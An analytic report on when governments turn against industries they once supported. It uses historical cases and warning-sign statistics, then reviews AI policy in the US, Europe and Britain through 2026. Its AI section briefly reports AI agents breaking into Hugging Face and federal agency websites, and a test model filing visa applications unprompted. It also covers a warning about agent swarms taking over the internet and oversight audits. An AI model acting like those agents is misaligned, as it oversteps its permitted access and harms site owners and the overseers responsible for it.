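The risk rises and then falls, as Carpenter and Lewis found for agencies. With three to six turns in each group, chance could explain the differences. Even if the pattern is real, individual industries may not grow safer with age. Fragile industries tend to fall early, which leaves a larger share of sturdy ones in the older groups, so the average risk drops even if no single industry's risk has changed.

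The three early turns were also relatively easy to make, because the supersonic airliner depended on a yearly vote for money and the governments of China and El Salvador had almost nobody to persuade. An industry with many customers and support written into American law is more like the cases that took decades, so its rate for the first ten years is probably below 1.9 percent.

### Turns that come in waves

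The formula also assumes that turns are independent, so that a turn against one industry doesn't make a turn against another more likely. But in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), a history of the political power of American business, the political scientist David Vogel describes how business lost one fight after another over regulation from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, then regained its influence later in the 1970s. Congress passed an auto safety law in 1966, laws on clean air and workplace safety in 1970, and a law creating a consumer product safety agency in 1972. Vogel thinks a strong economy made this possible, because voters who take prosperity for granted believe that companies can afford new rules.

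Two of the five American turns in the table, against the supersonic airliner in 1971 and nuclear power in 1974, fall in the decade from 1966 to 1975. The seven American industries then under federal protection had 64 industry-years in that decade, so the rate was 3.1 percent a year, compared with 0.7 percent in all other years. If turns fell at random, two or more of the five would land in that decade about one time in eight, so the table alone is weak evidence of a wave. New laws against other industries in the same years strengthen the case for one, as does the cigarette advertising ban, which falls just short of a turn by the definition used here.

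Because turns come in waves, the estimate is less certain than it would be if the cases were independent. If turns tended to come in pairs with a common cause, 12 turns would provide about as much information as six independent ones, and the plausible range for the chance of a turn within five years would widen from 5–15 percent to 3–19 percent.

They also mean that few years have a rate close to the average. At the American rates above, an industry faces about a 3 percent chance of a turn over five ordinary years and about 14 percent over five years like those around 1970. The forecast depends heavily on which kind of period it is, and a long-run average cannot show that without current evidence.

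## Which signs came first, and how far ahead

Current evidence can improve on the long-run average only if some signs reliably appear before governments turn against industries. A useful sign must appear early enough to matter and be less common where no turn follows. People who compile lists of warning signs usually check only whether the signs appeared early enough.

Nine possible warning signs recur in the histories of the eighteen industries. The table shows how long each sign had been clearly present when the government turned against the industry.

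| Sign | Came before a turn, and by how long | No turn followed, or the sign came afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Critical press coverage | US asbestos, 25 years; US nuclear power, about 5 years; British diesel cars, 2 years | US social media, since about 2018 |
| Hearings before unfriendly committees | US tobacco, 10 years; US nuclear power, up to 4 years; US supersonic airliner, 10 months | US social media, since 2018 |
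| Hostile public opinion | US tobacco, about 30 years; GM crops in Europe, up to 3 years | US social media, since at least 2020; US nuclear power, after the turn |
| Companies' internal documents | US asbestos, 12 years; US tobacco, about 10 years; Australian social media, 3 years | US oil, since 2015; US social media, since 2021 |
| Suits by state attorneys general | US opioids, 13 years; US tobacco, about 10 years | US oil, since 2018; US social media, since 2020 |
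| State and local restrictions | US tobacco, 31 years; US opioids, about 3 years | US GM crops, where Congress overrode Vermont; US social media |
| Insurers withdrawing cover | US asbestos, 71 years and again about 3 years; US nuclear power, 17 years | US civil aviation, 2001 |
| Defections by insiders | US tobacco, about 10 years; Australian social media, 3 years; US supersonic airliner, 10 months | US social media, since 2021; US opioids, 3 years after the turn |
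| Parties competing to be harsher | Australian social media, 5 months | US social media, since 2024; US opioids, 4 years after the turn |

China and El Salvador are missing because almost none of these signs appeared before their governments turned. The signs are useful in countries where reporters, judges and local governments can act without the national government's permission.

### Press coverage and media storms

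Headlines about nuclear power turned critical several years before governments did. For asbestos, press coverage pushed governments into small steps long before a large one. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes a 1982 British television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who was dying after a few months' work in an asbestos factory. The government responded by carrying out an earlier inquiry's recommendations, and by 1984 it had licensed asbestos contractors and lowered the exposure limits. It did not ban all asbestos until 1998.

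In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) tested how strongly Congress responds to the press. They sorted 31,034 front-page New York Times stories and 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006 by subject, and compared 16 domestic topics month by month. They focused on media storms, defined as coverage that grows by at least 150 percent in a week, fills at least a fifth of the front page and lasts a week or more. They counted 61 domestic storms, including one over the collapse of the energy company Enron.

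When a topic's share of the front page over the previous three months was one percentage point higher, its share of hearings was 0.26 points higher. Each month with a media storm in that period added another 0.13 points. In separate analyses of stormy and calm periods, the effect of front-page share was 0.68 points in stormy periods and 0.20 in calm ones, although there were so few storms that chance could account for part of the gap.

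The effect of storms is easy to exaggerate. Because the estimates include a negative term for the storm itself, a storm topic got more hearings than a topic with the same amount of steady coverage only if it filled about 18 percent or more of the front page over three months. The model explains only about 5 percent of the monthly variation within topics. Hearings also generate news, though the press seemed to influence Congress more than Congress influenced the press.

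A storm therefore gives one to three months' notice of more hearings, which is much less than notice of a turn.

### Hearings before unfriendly committees

Baumgartner and Jones counted hearings on nuclear power and a few other issues, and this work grew into a database covering every subject. Coders assigned each of its 67,291 congressional hearings to one of 226 subtopics (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson 2000, *Studying Policy Dynamics*). Keyword searches are quicker but misleading over long periods, because vocabulary changes and indexers add more keywords to each record over time.

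Which committee holds a hearing matters because its chair chooses the witnesses. Strict rules decide which committee handles a bill, but committees have more freedom to hold hearings that are not about a bill. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner argue in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* that ambitious chairs use such hearings to claim new subjects or to force a rival committee to act. Senator William Proxmire, the supersonic airliner's leading opponent, chaired the subcommittee that heard Russell Train's warning about the stratosphere in May 1970. The subcommittee had no control over the airliner's budget, but Congress ended the funding ten months later.

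Hostile hearings can also substitute for a government turning against an industry. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do, because Congress could punish an agency that ignores them. An agency may then tighten its rules just enough to satisfy the committee. Social media executives have testified for more than eight years without their companies losing their legal shield.

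### What voters think and how much they care

Polls can measure whether people dislike an industry or whether they care enough to vote on it. Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country comes closer to measuring the second. Disapproval alone is a poor guide to when a government will turn against an industry, as it was for nuclear power and in the quiet politics of social media.

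The ranking of problems was not a much better predictor. In Walgrave and colleagues' model, the share of people who named a topic in response to Gallup's question had no significant effect on the next month's hearings. Short-term movements in the ranking may be too small to show an effect, since most topics barely appear in it.

Voters who follow politics closely may matter more than the wider public. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?*, from a New York University research center, reports that these constituents influence which subjects state lawmakers take up. State news outlets have a more moderate influence, and national outlets such as CNN and Fox News have little. The number of people who write to lawmakers or attend meetings about an industry is probably more useful for forecasting than the industry's approval rating.

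### Documents, insiders and attorneys general

Leaks are easy to date but hard to compare, because some show that executives lied and others only embarrass them. In tobacco and asbestos, documents changed jury verdicts well before they changed national policy.

Leaks are also common in industries that governments continue to champion. In 2015 journalists published Exxon's climate research from decades earlier, and in 2020 Congress released messages in which Boeing employees mocked the 737 MAX airliner and its regulators. Congress tightened aircraft certification after the Boeing scandal, but the US government still champions both oil and aviation.

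Insiders speak out less often, and researchers can count their resignations, testimony and sworn statements. Their rank matters. For example, senators could not dismiss Train, a White House official, as a campaigner. But Joseph Rannazzisi, the former Drug Enforcement Administration official who accused Congress of weakening the agency, spoke out on television in 2017, three years after the turn against opioids.

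Suits by attorneys general are best measured by how many states join and whether officials of both parties take part. A single early suit means little. West Virginia's attorney general sued Purdue Pharma in 2001, but most states sued only after the federal government had turned against the industry. Rhode Island sued oil companies over climate change in 2018, and several other states followed, almost all of them with Democratic attorneys general. Almost every state sued the tobacco companies, and 46 states sued Facebook over competition in 2020, but a judge dismissed the Facebook case. Broad coalitions of states seem to predict settlements better than they predict a national turn.

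### Insurers

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a danger, so their decisions seem likely to reflect what they really think of the risk. When they withdraw from an industry, they refuse applications, raise prices and add exclusions, which are clauses that remove a risk from a policy.

Gee and Greenberg report that American and Canadian insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers by 1918, twelve years before the British government's study of asbestos textile workers and 71 years before the American ban. Insurers nevertheless went on selling liability cover to asbestos manufacturers for decades. Exclusions for asbestos became standard in American liability policies only in the mid-1980s, after thousands of workers had sued and about three years before the ban. American pollution claims, many of them about asbestos, nearly ruined Lloyd's of London in the early 1990s.

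When insurers withdraw from an industry, the government can also respond by supporting it more. In the 1950s private insurers would cover a reactor accident only up to $60 million, so Congress limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers canceled much of the airlines' cover for war and terrorism, and the federal government insured the airlines itself. In both cases officials wanted the industry to continue and treated the lack of insurance as a problem to fix.

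Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that remove generative AI from commercial liability policies. One excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as libel, and the other two are narrower. A lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counts 2,369 records of such exclusions in force in August 2026, when no state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create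 Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

These clauses resemble the refusals of the 1950s more than the asbestos exclusions of the 1980s, because insurers are adding them with few past claims to go on. An insurer that cannot estimate a loss may exclude it whether the danger is large or small.

### Do state laws lead to federal ones?

Posner (2010), in *State Laboratories and National Policy Reforms*, observes that most bold proposals in Washington began in the states. This covers only ideas that reached Washington, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how often state laws later become national.

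*Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) covers 170 policies that began in the states, of which 81, or 48 percent, became national through Congress, the courts or a president's order. The policies range from marriage to drug sales, so 48 percent is not the chance that a restriction on an industry will become national. It is probably also too high for state laws in general, because researchers are more likely to record policies that spread to many states than ones that stopped after a few.

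There is also no reliable number of state adoptions after which the national government acts. On average, 24.8 states had adopted a policy before the national government did, but the number ranged almost evenly from one to nearly fifty. Connor and Clauset also tried to predict which policies would become national from 40 traits, including the policy's subject and the wealth, ideology and reputation for innovation of the first states to adopt it. Their models were right about 57 percent of the time, while guessing "no" for every policy would have been right 52 percent of the time.

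Speed was easier to predict. Using only the dates of the first five state laws, the researchers' model gave a 39 percent chance that same-sex marriage would become national within two years of 2015, when it actually did. The model did equally well for limits on the sale of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine, which Congress adopted in March 2006 after 15 states had passed laws in 2005. But the researchers already knew the outcomes when they chose these two tests. Their median forecast for both national marijuana legalization and national "stand your ground" self-defense laws was 2023, and neither had happened by the end of that year. This is only mild evidence against the model, because a median forecast leaves an even chance of a later date.

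Other studies show weaker links between the levels of government. *Policy Attention in State and Nation* (Lowery, Gray and Baumgartner 2008) compared state bills with congressional hearings in 12 policy areas in the late 1990s and found little evidence that the states' priorities influenced those of Congress. The study looked only a year or so ahead and had at most 48 observations, so it could have missed a slow effect. It also cites research showing that the federal government later adopted nearly 60 percent of state welfare experiments from 1978 to 1996. Welfare is a favorable case for such influence because the federal government paid for much of the program.

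Local laws can build momentum for a wider law or reduce the pressure for one. Shipan and Volden (2006) found that city smoking restrictions made a state law more likely where legislators were full-time professionals or health groups were strong, and less likely elsewhere.

A federal law that follows state laws may also favor the industry. Companies that face different rules in each state often ask Congress for a single mild law, as food manufacturers did after Vermont required labels on genetically modified food. The number of state laws is a better sign of whether Congress will act than of which side it will take.

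### Parties competing to be harsher

Competition between parties to be stricter is the hardest sign to measure. A rough test is whether each party's latest proposal is stricter than the other's previous one. In 1970 President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival at the next election, tried to outdo each other on air pollution, and by the end of the year Congress had ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent. Australia's parties competed in the same way over the age limit for social media.

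Agreement between parties is a weaker sign that a government will turn against an industry than competition between them. House leaders could ignore the Senate's nearly unanimous vote for the Kids Online Safety Act because neither party expected to lose an election over the bill.

### Turning a sign into a probability

A forecaster can weigh a sign by its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears before turns divided by how often it appears when no turn follows. If a sign appeared before 8 of 10 turns and in 4 of 10 cases without a turn, its ratio would be 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2.

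The ratio multiplies the odds rather than the probability. A 12 percent forecast means odds of 0.12 to 0.88, or 0.136. Doubling that gives 0.273, which converts back to a probability of about 21 percent (0.273 divided by 1.273). If the forecaster looks for the sign and does not find it, the ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or one third, and the forecast falls to about 4 percent. A sign that appears in most turns is therefore often more informative when it is absent.

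On this record, the release of companies' internal documents barely changes the forecast of a turn. Among the eleven American industries, such documents became public before two of the five turns, those against tobacco and asbestos, and in three of the six industries without a turn: social media, oil and aviation. Dividing the first rate, 0.4, by the second, 0.5, gives a ratio of 0.8, which would lower a 12 percent forecast to about 10 percent. Leaving out the Boeing messages raises the ratio to 1.2 and the forecast to 14 percent.

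Even this count is not quite fair, because oil and aviation have each had government support for most of a century and so have had more time to have scandals. A better test would compare periods of equal length, such as the five years before each turn and randomly chosen five-year periods that were not followed by one. Researchers would have to code all nine signs for every industry and year, which nobody appears to have done.

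### Signs that move together

If two signs each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and are independent, their combined ratio is 4, which raises a 12 percent forecast to 35 percent. Five such signs would raise the same 12 percent forecast to 81 percent. Multiplying the ratios is a mistake when the signs have the same cause.

In the autumn of 2021, Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook produced a leak, a defection, a burst of critical coverage and a Senate hearing within about a month. A checklist would have counted these as four signs, although they all came from one event. More than five years later, the United States still had not turned against the platforms.

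The ratio for a second sign should be calculated only from cases in which the first has already appeared. Suppose a leak occurred in 8 of 10 turns and 4 of 10 non-turns, and a hostile hearing followed in 7 of those 8 turns and 3 of those 4 non-turns. The hearing's ratio is then 0.875 divided by 0.75, or about 1.2. Together the two signs raise the forecast from 12 to 24 percent. Treating them as independent would raise it to 35 percent.

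The safest approach is to group related signs and count each group once. Press coverage, leaks, defections and hearings usually belong together. State laws and attorney general suits often share organizers. Insurers' decisions are more independent because they respond to expected claims, although a wave of lawsuits can cause both those decisions and the other signs.

### Whether and when

The signs that a turn is likely may differ from the signs of when it will come. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) reports Wolfe's research on bills in Congress, which found that media coverage affected how long a bill took to become law but had no direct effect on whether it passed. Connor and Clauset's forecasts are also limited to timing, because they assume that the policy will eventually become national.

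Signs that appear a decade or more ahead, such as leaks, insurers' first refusals of coverage and early local bans, can at most suggest that an industry is vulnerable. Veto points and the kind of support the industry receives probably matter more. Signs that appear less than a year ahead, such as a scheduled vote that opponents might win, an approaching election and two parties competing to be stricter, are better for predicting when a government will turn against it.

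A forecaster estimating the chance of a turn within two years should give the long-lead signs little weight. If a sign doubled the long-run rate of 1.9 percent a year, that chance would rise only from 3.7 to 7.3 percent. Signs also become less informative with time. Hostile opinion in 2020 was a reason to expect action against social media soon, but it is weaker evidence after six more years without a turn.

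### The trouble with signs chosen afterwards

Signs chosen after the outcome is known can seem predictive by chance. A sign with no predictive value that appears in half of all cases would precede at least four of the five American turns about 19 percent of the time. With nine such signs, unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one would do so is about 85 percent.

The lead time also depends on which event is counted as the sign, so a historian who expects short leads can usually find one. Insurers' withdrawal from asbestos, for example, came either 71 years or three years before the American ban, depending on which refusal to insure is counted.

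Earlier researchers had studied individual policies and concluded that laws spread from wealthy, urban or innovative states. Connor and Clauset found that those traits predicted almost nothing across 170 policies, because they were about as common among the failures as among the successes. As a source of signs, *Late lessons from early warnings* has the same weakness as the earlier studies, because the European Environment Agency collected mostly hazards that proved real.

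The remedy is to define each sign and its starting date in advance, check whether it also appeared in industries that kept their support, and then test it on cases other than those that suggested it. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023), a study of how news spreads across outlets, similarly proposes matching each media storm with a comparable story that never became one.

The nine signs in the table have not passed such a test, because they were judged on the same cases that suggested them. A forecaster can allow for this by moving each ratio closer to 1. One simple way is to take the square root, which turns a ratio of 2 into 1.4. The 12 percent forecast then rises to 16 percent instead of 21.

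## National governments and AI: support since 2025 and where it has weakened

Since January 2025 the US government has championed AI more openly than it ever did social media. But in 2026 it tried to bar one leading AI company from defense work and blocked two of that company's products for about two weeks. Whether these steps amount to a turn against the industry depends on how much weight to give decisions that affected a single company.

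### What Washington gave the industry

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the largest AI models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made American dominance in AI a goal of federal policy and told agencies to undo what they had done under Biden's order. January 23, 2025, is the best starting date for the first clock, which had run for 1 year and 10 months by December 2026. Starting it in February 2019, when Trump's first administration made AI research a federal priority, would add almost six years.

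In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* treats the speech as typical of officials' views at the time.

The support itself took several forms:

- Land and power: in July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers and open federal land to them. The Energy Department offered four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.
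- Government purchases: the same month the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- Chip exports: in May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule, days before companies had to comply, that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.
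- Deregulation: the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous" rules, in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Congress wrote little of the US government's support for AI into law, so a hostile president could withdraw most of it as quickly as Trump reversed the campaign against crypto. The main tax benefit, a 2025 provision that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year, applies to every industry.

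### The attempt to override the states

AI companies' top priority was a federal law that would override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most such laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. That autumn, Republican leaders tried to add an override of state AI laws to the annual defense bill but gave up for lack of votes.

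On December 11 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order had the Justice Department set up a team to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. In the spring of 2026 officials directly pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency, according to an Axios report that Platformer cites.

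Despite this, state legislatures were still passing AI laws in September 2026, mostly on chatbots and automated decisions, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Plaintiffs have also begun to use state law in court. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Plaintiffs in a class action over the breach cite California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own.

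### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Defense Department officials insisted that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, permit "all lawful use" of its technology. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems. It keeps a company's products out of military contracts. Trump also told civilian agencies to stop using Claude.

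A federal judge in California blocked much of this in March while the case continued. In early May the administration was still defending the label in court, according to Platformer, whose columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic.

The label counts as a loss of support on the turning scale, but only for Anthropic. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the dispute's peak, so the industry as a whole did not lose support.

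### Mythos changes officials' minds

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed the company's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the larger group and government users, which the company denies.

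Some government officials were phasing out Anthropic's models over six months because of the Pentagon dispute, while others were trying to get one of those models, Mythos, into more agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government early access to their models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviews them. The center was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he said its standards would no longer limit innovators. The administration resumed testing models before release about fifteen months after abolishing Biden's version.

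### The June 2026 order

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that made the reviews more formal. Earlier drafts had sought 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the final order asks for up to 30. The postponement in May changed little, since the signed text was almost identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

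The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of how well the model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The 30 days run before that limited release, so the public may wait longer.
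3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical systems such as banks and power grids can repair weaknesses first.

The order also provides that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and its terms restrict no one.

Later that month officials went much further and banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, fearing that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that officials had to use export-control law because the United States has no AI safety law. The ban was the harshest federal act against an AI company so far. It showed that the government could stop a product with existing powers, though only by using a law that Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers.

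### Trump rejects a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked AI companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

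Two days later, Trump called the danger "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, during a conference in Los Angeles. Trump mainly argued that the United States must stay ahead of China. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them.

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, responded by accusing Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that hold back newer rivals. He added that the companies faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that any company frightened by its own models could simply stop.

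The suspicion is reasonable, since food manufacturers sought a federal law to escape Vermont's labeling requirement. But a joint slowdown would also reduce the leading companies' sales. Amodei asked for a collective rule because a company that stops alone loses ground to competitors. Huang, who dismisses the risks, also has a commercial interest, because a slowdown would reduce chip orders.

The case for oversight grew stronger in the following weeks. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gained access to the websites of three US federal agencies, and on September 28 it canceled the release of its latest model, according to *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

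### A new name and an accord

On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had tested the name in an online poll, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored it over "superior intelligence".

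The order uses the existing federal definition of AI, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it includes a spam filter as well as Claude. The renaming is a public endorsement and changes no company's rights. Trump also gave the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. This less noticed instruction may matter more than the renaming, because the new definition could decide which products a future law covers.

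The same day, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised to adopt controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its safety staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. Each also agreed to outside audits and to progress reviews by a board committee independent of management. Nadella attended the meeting, but Microsoft did not sign.

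The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force to coordinate AI policy on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. Trump told the group to keep America in the lead while protecting US interests, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). This resembles the double role of the old Atomic Energy Commission.

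Members of the administration disagree about how much oversight to impose. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael fear that new rules would slow development or reduce competition.

On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. The next day the task force declared that AI companies must report and fix such incidents, and called this a national security obligation instead of a voluntary step. It named no penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

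The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, which gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group asked the president's science advisers to study the risks and did not discuss new laws or rules.

On December 3 the White House published the first deadlines under the accord (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31 each of the six companies is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its independent board committee. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to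 finish.

Kupor argues that audits and reports to boards can work almost as well as regulation, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. That law gives executives a reason not to lie about an audit, but it does not require them to hold back a model that fails one. The FTC might partly fill this gap, because it can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with Facebook's privacy promises. But Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

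### A turn, or championing with conditions?

The table places each American step on the turning scale.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Level on the turning scale |
|---|---|---|
| February | Pentagon moves to label Anthropic a supply chain risk | Loss of support, for one company |
| May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to early government testing | None; voluntary |
| June 2 | Order asks for up to 30 days of early access | None; voluntary |
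| June | Export-control ban on two Anthropic models | Binding restriction, on one company for about two weeks |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the accord | None; voluntary |
| October 9 | Task force declares incident reporting mandatory | Binding in name, with no stated penalty |
| December 3 | Companies accept deadlines under the accord | None; voluntary |

By the definition used here, the United States had not turned against AI by early December 2026. The June ban came closest, because Anthropic earns its money by selling access to its models, but the ban ended within weeks and did not apply to Anthropic's competitors. The halt of Ant Group's share sale did not count as China's turn either, because it also affected only one company. If any binding restriction on a leading company counted, the American turn would date to June 2026, 1 year and 5 months after the first clock started.

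The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure. A company that needs federal contracts, permits or export licenses has good reason to accept a request, and Anthropic's treatment in February showed the possible consequences of refusing. The reporting duty also goes further than the June order, because the task force no longer presents cooperation as a choice.

Still, the administration kept nearly all its support for AI. The conditions it attached concern hacking and national security and do not cover jobs, electricity bills or the spread of AI products. They tightened between May and October, mostly after specific incidents. Kupor described the president's orders as a ban on bottlenecks.

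### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety by the autumn of 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters at the September meeting that the proposals of a House task force on AI had become obsolete as the technology advanced, and that consensus was "elusive". Several bills would nevertheless go well beyond the accord:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to an Energy Department testing program before release. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.
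- The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, so that people harmed by a defective one could sue its maker.
- Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act points the other way. Companies could apply for exemptions from federal rules that get in the way of testing new AI products.

The Risk Evaluation Act would clearly be a turn against the AI industry, because it would let the government keep a product off the market. The AI LEAD Act is harder to classify because it would not end subsidies or ban sales. But it would expose AI companies to lawsuits, which did more damage to the asbestos industry than regulators did.

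On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's article that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and would not require model evaluators to have a license. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

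The advocates have a point, since it is hard to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. But the draft would give officials an explicit power to stop a dangerous model, which they lacked in June, and would require them to justify any use of that power to a judge. Trump could veto any bill, even after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

### Europe loosens its rules

The European Union restricted AI before it began heavily promoting the technology. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, and the obligations apply in stages. The law bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens by their behavior, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment.

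In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, most of which were due in August 2026, arguing that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed in May 2026 to delay the rules until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties of developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, stayed in place. Europe was therefore becoming more accommodating to the industry in 2026, though it still imposed more binding rules on it than the United States did.

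Britain retreated further from regulation, although it had no AI law to delay. The Labour Party promised before the July 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won, ministers repeatedly put off the bill and left AI to existing regulators. In January 2025 the government adopted a plan to attract data centers with special zones. The next month it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Because the promised rules never became a bill, they restricted no companies, and Britain's change was not a turn against the industry.

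### China's plans and the warning in Qiushi

China has attached conditions to its support for longer than the United States has. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security review and register a chatbot before offering it to the public. The government also promotes AI across the economy, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents in key sectors by 2027.

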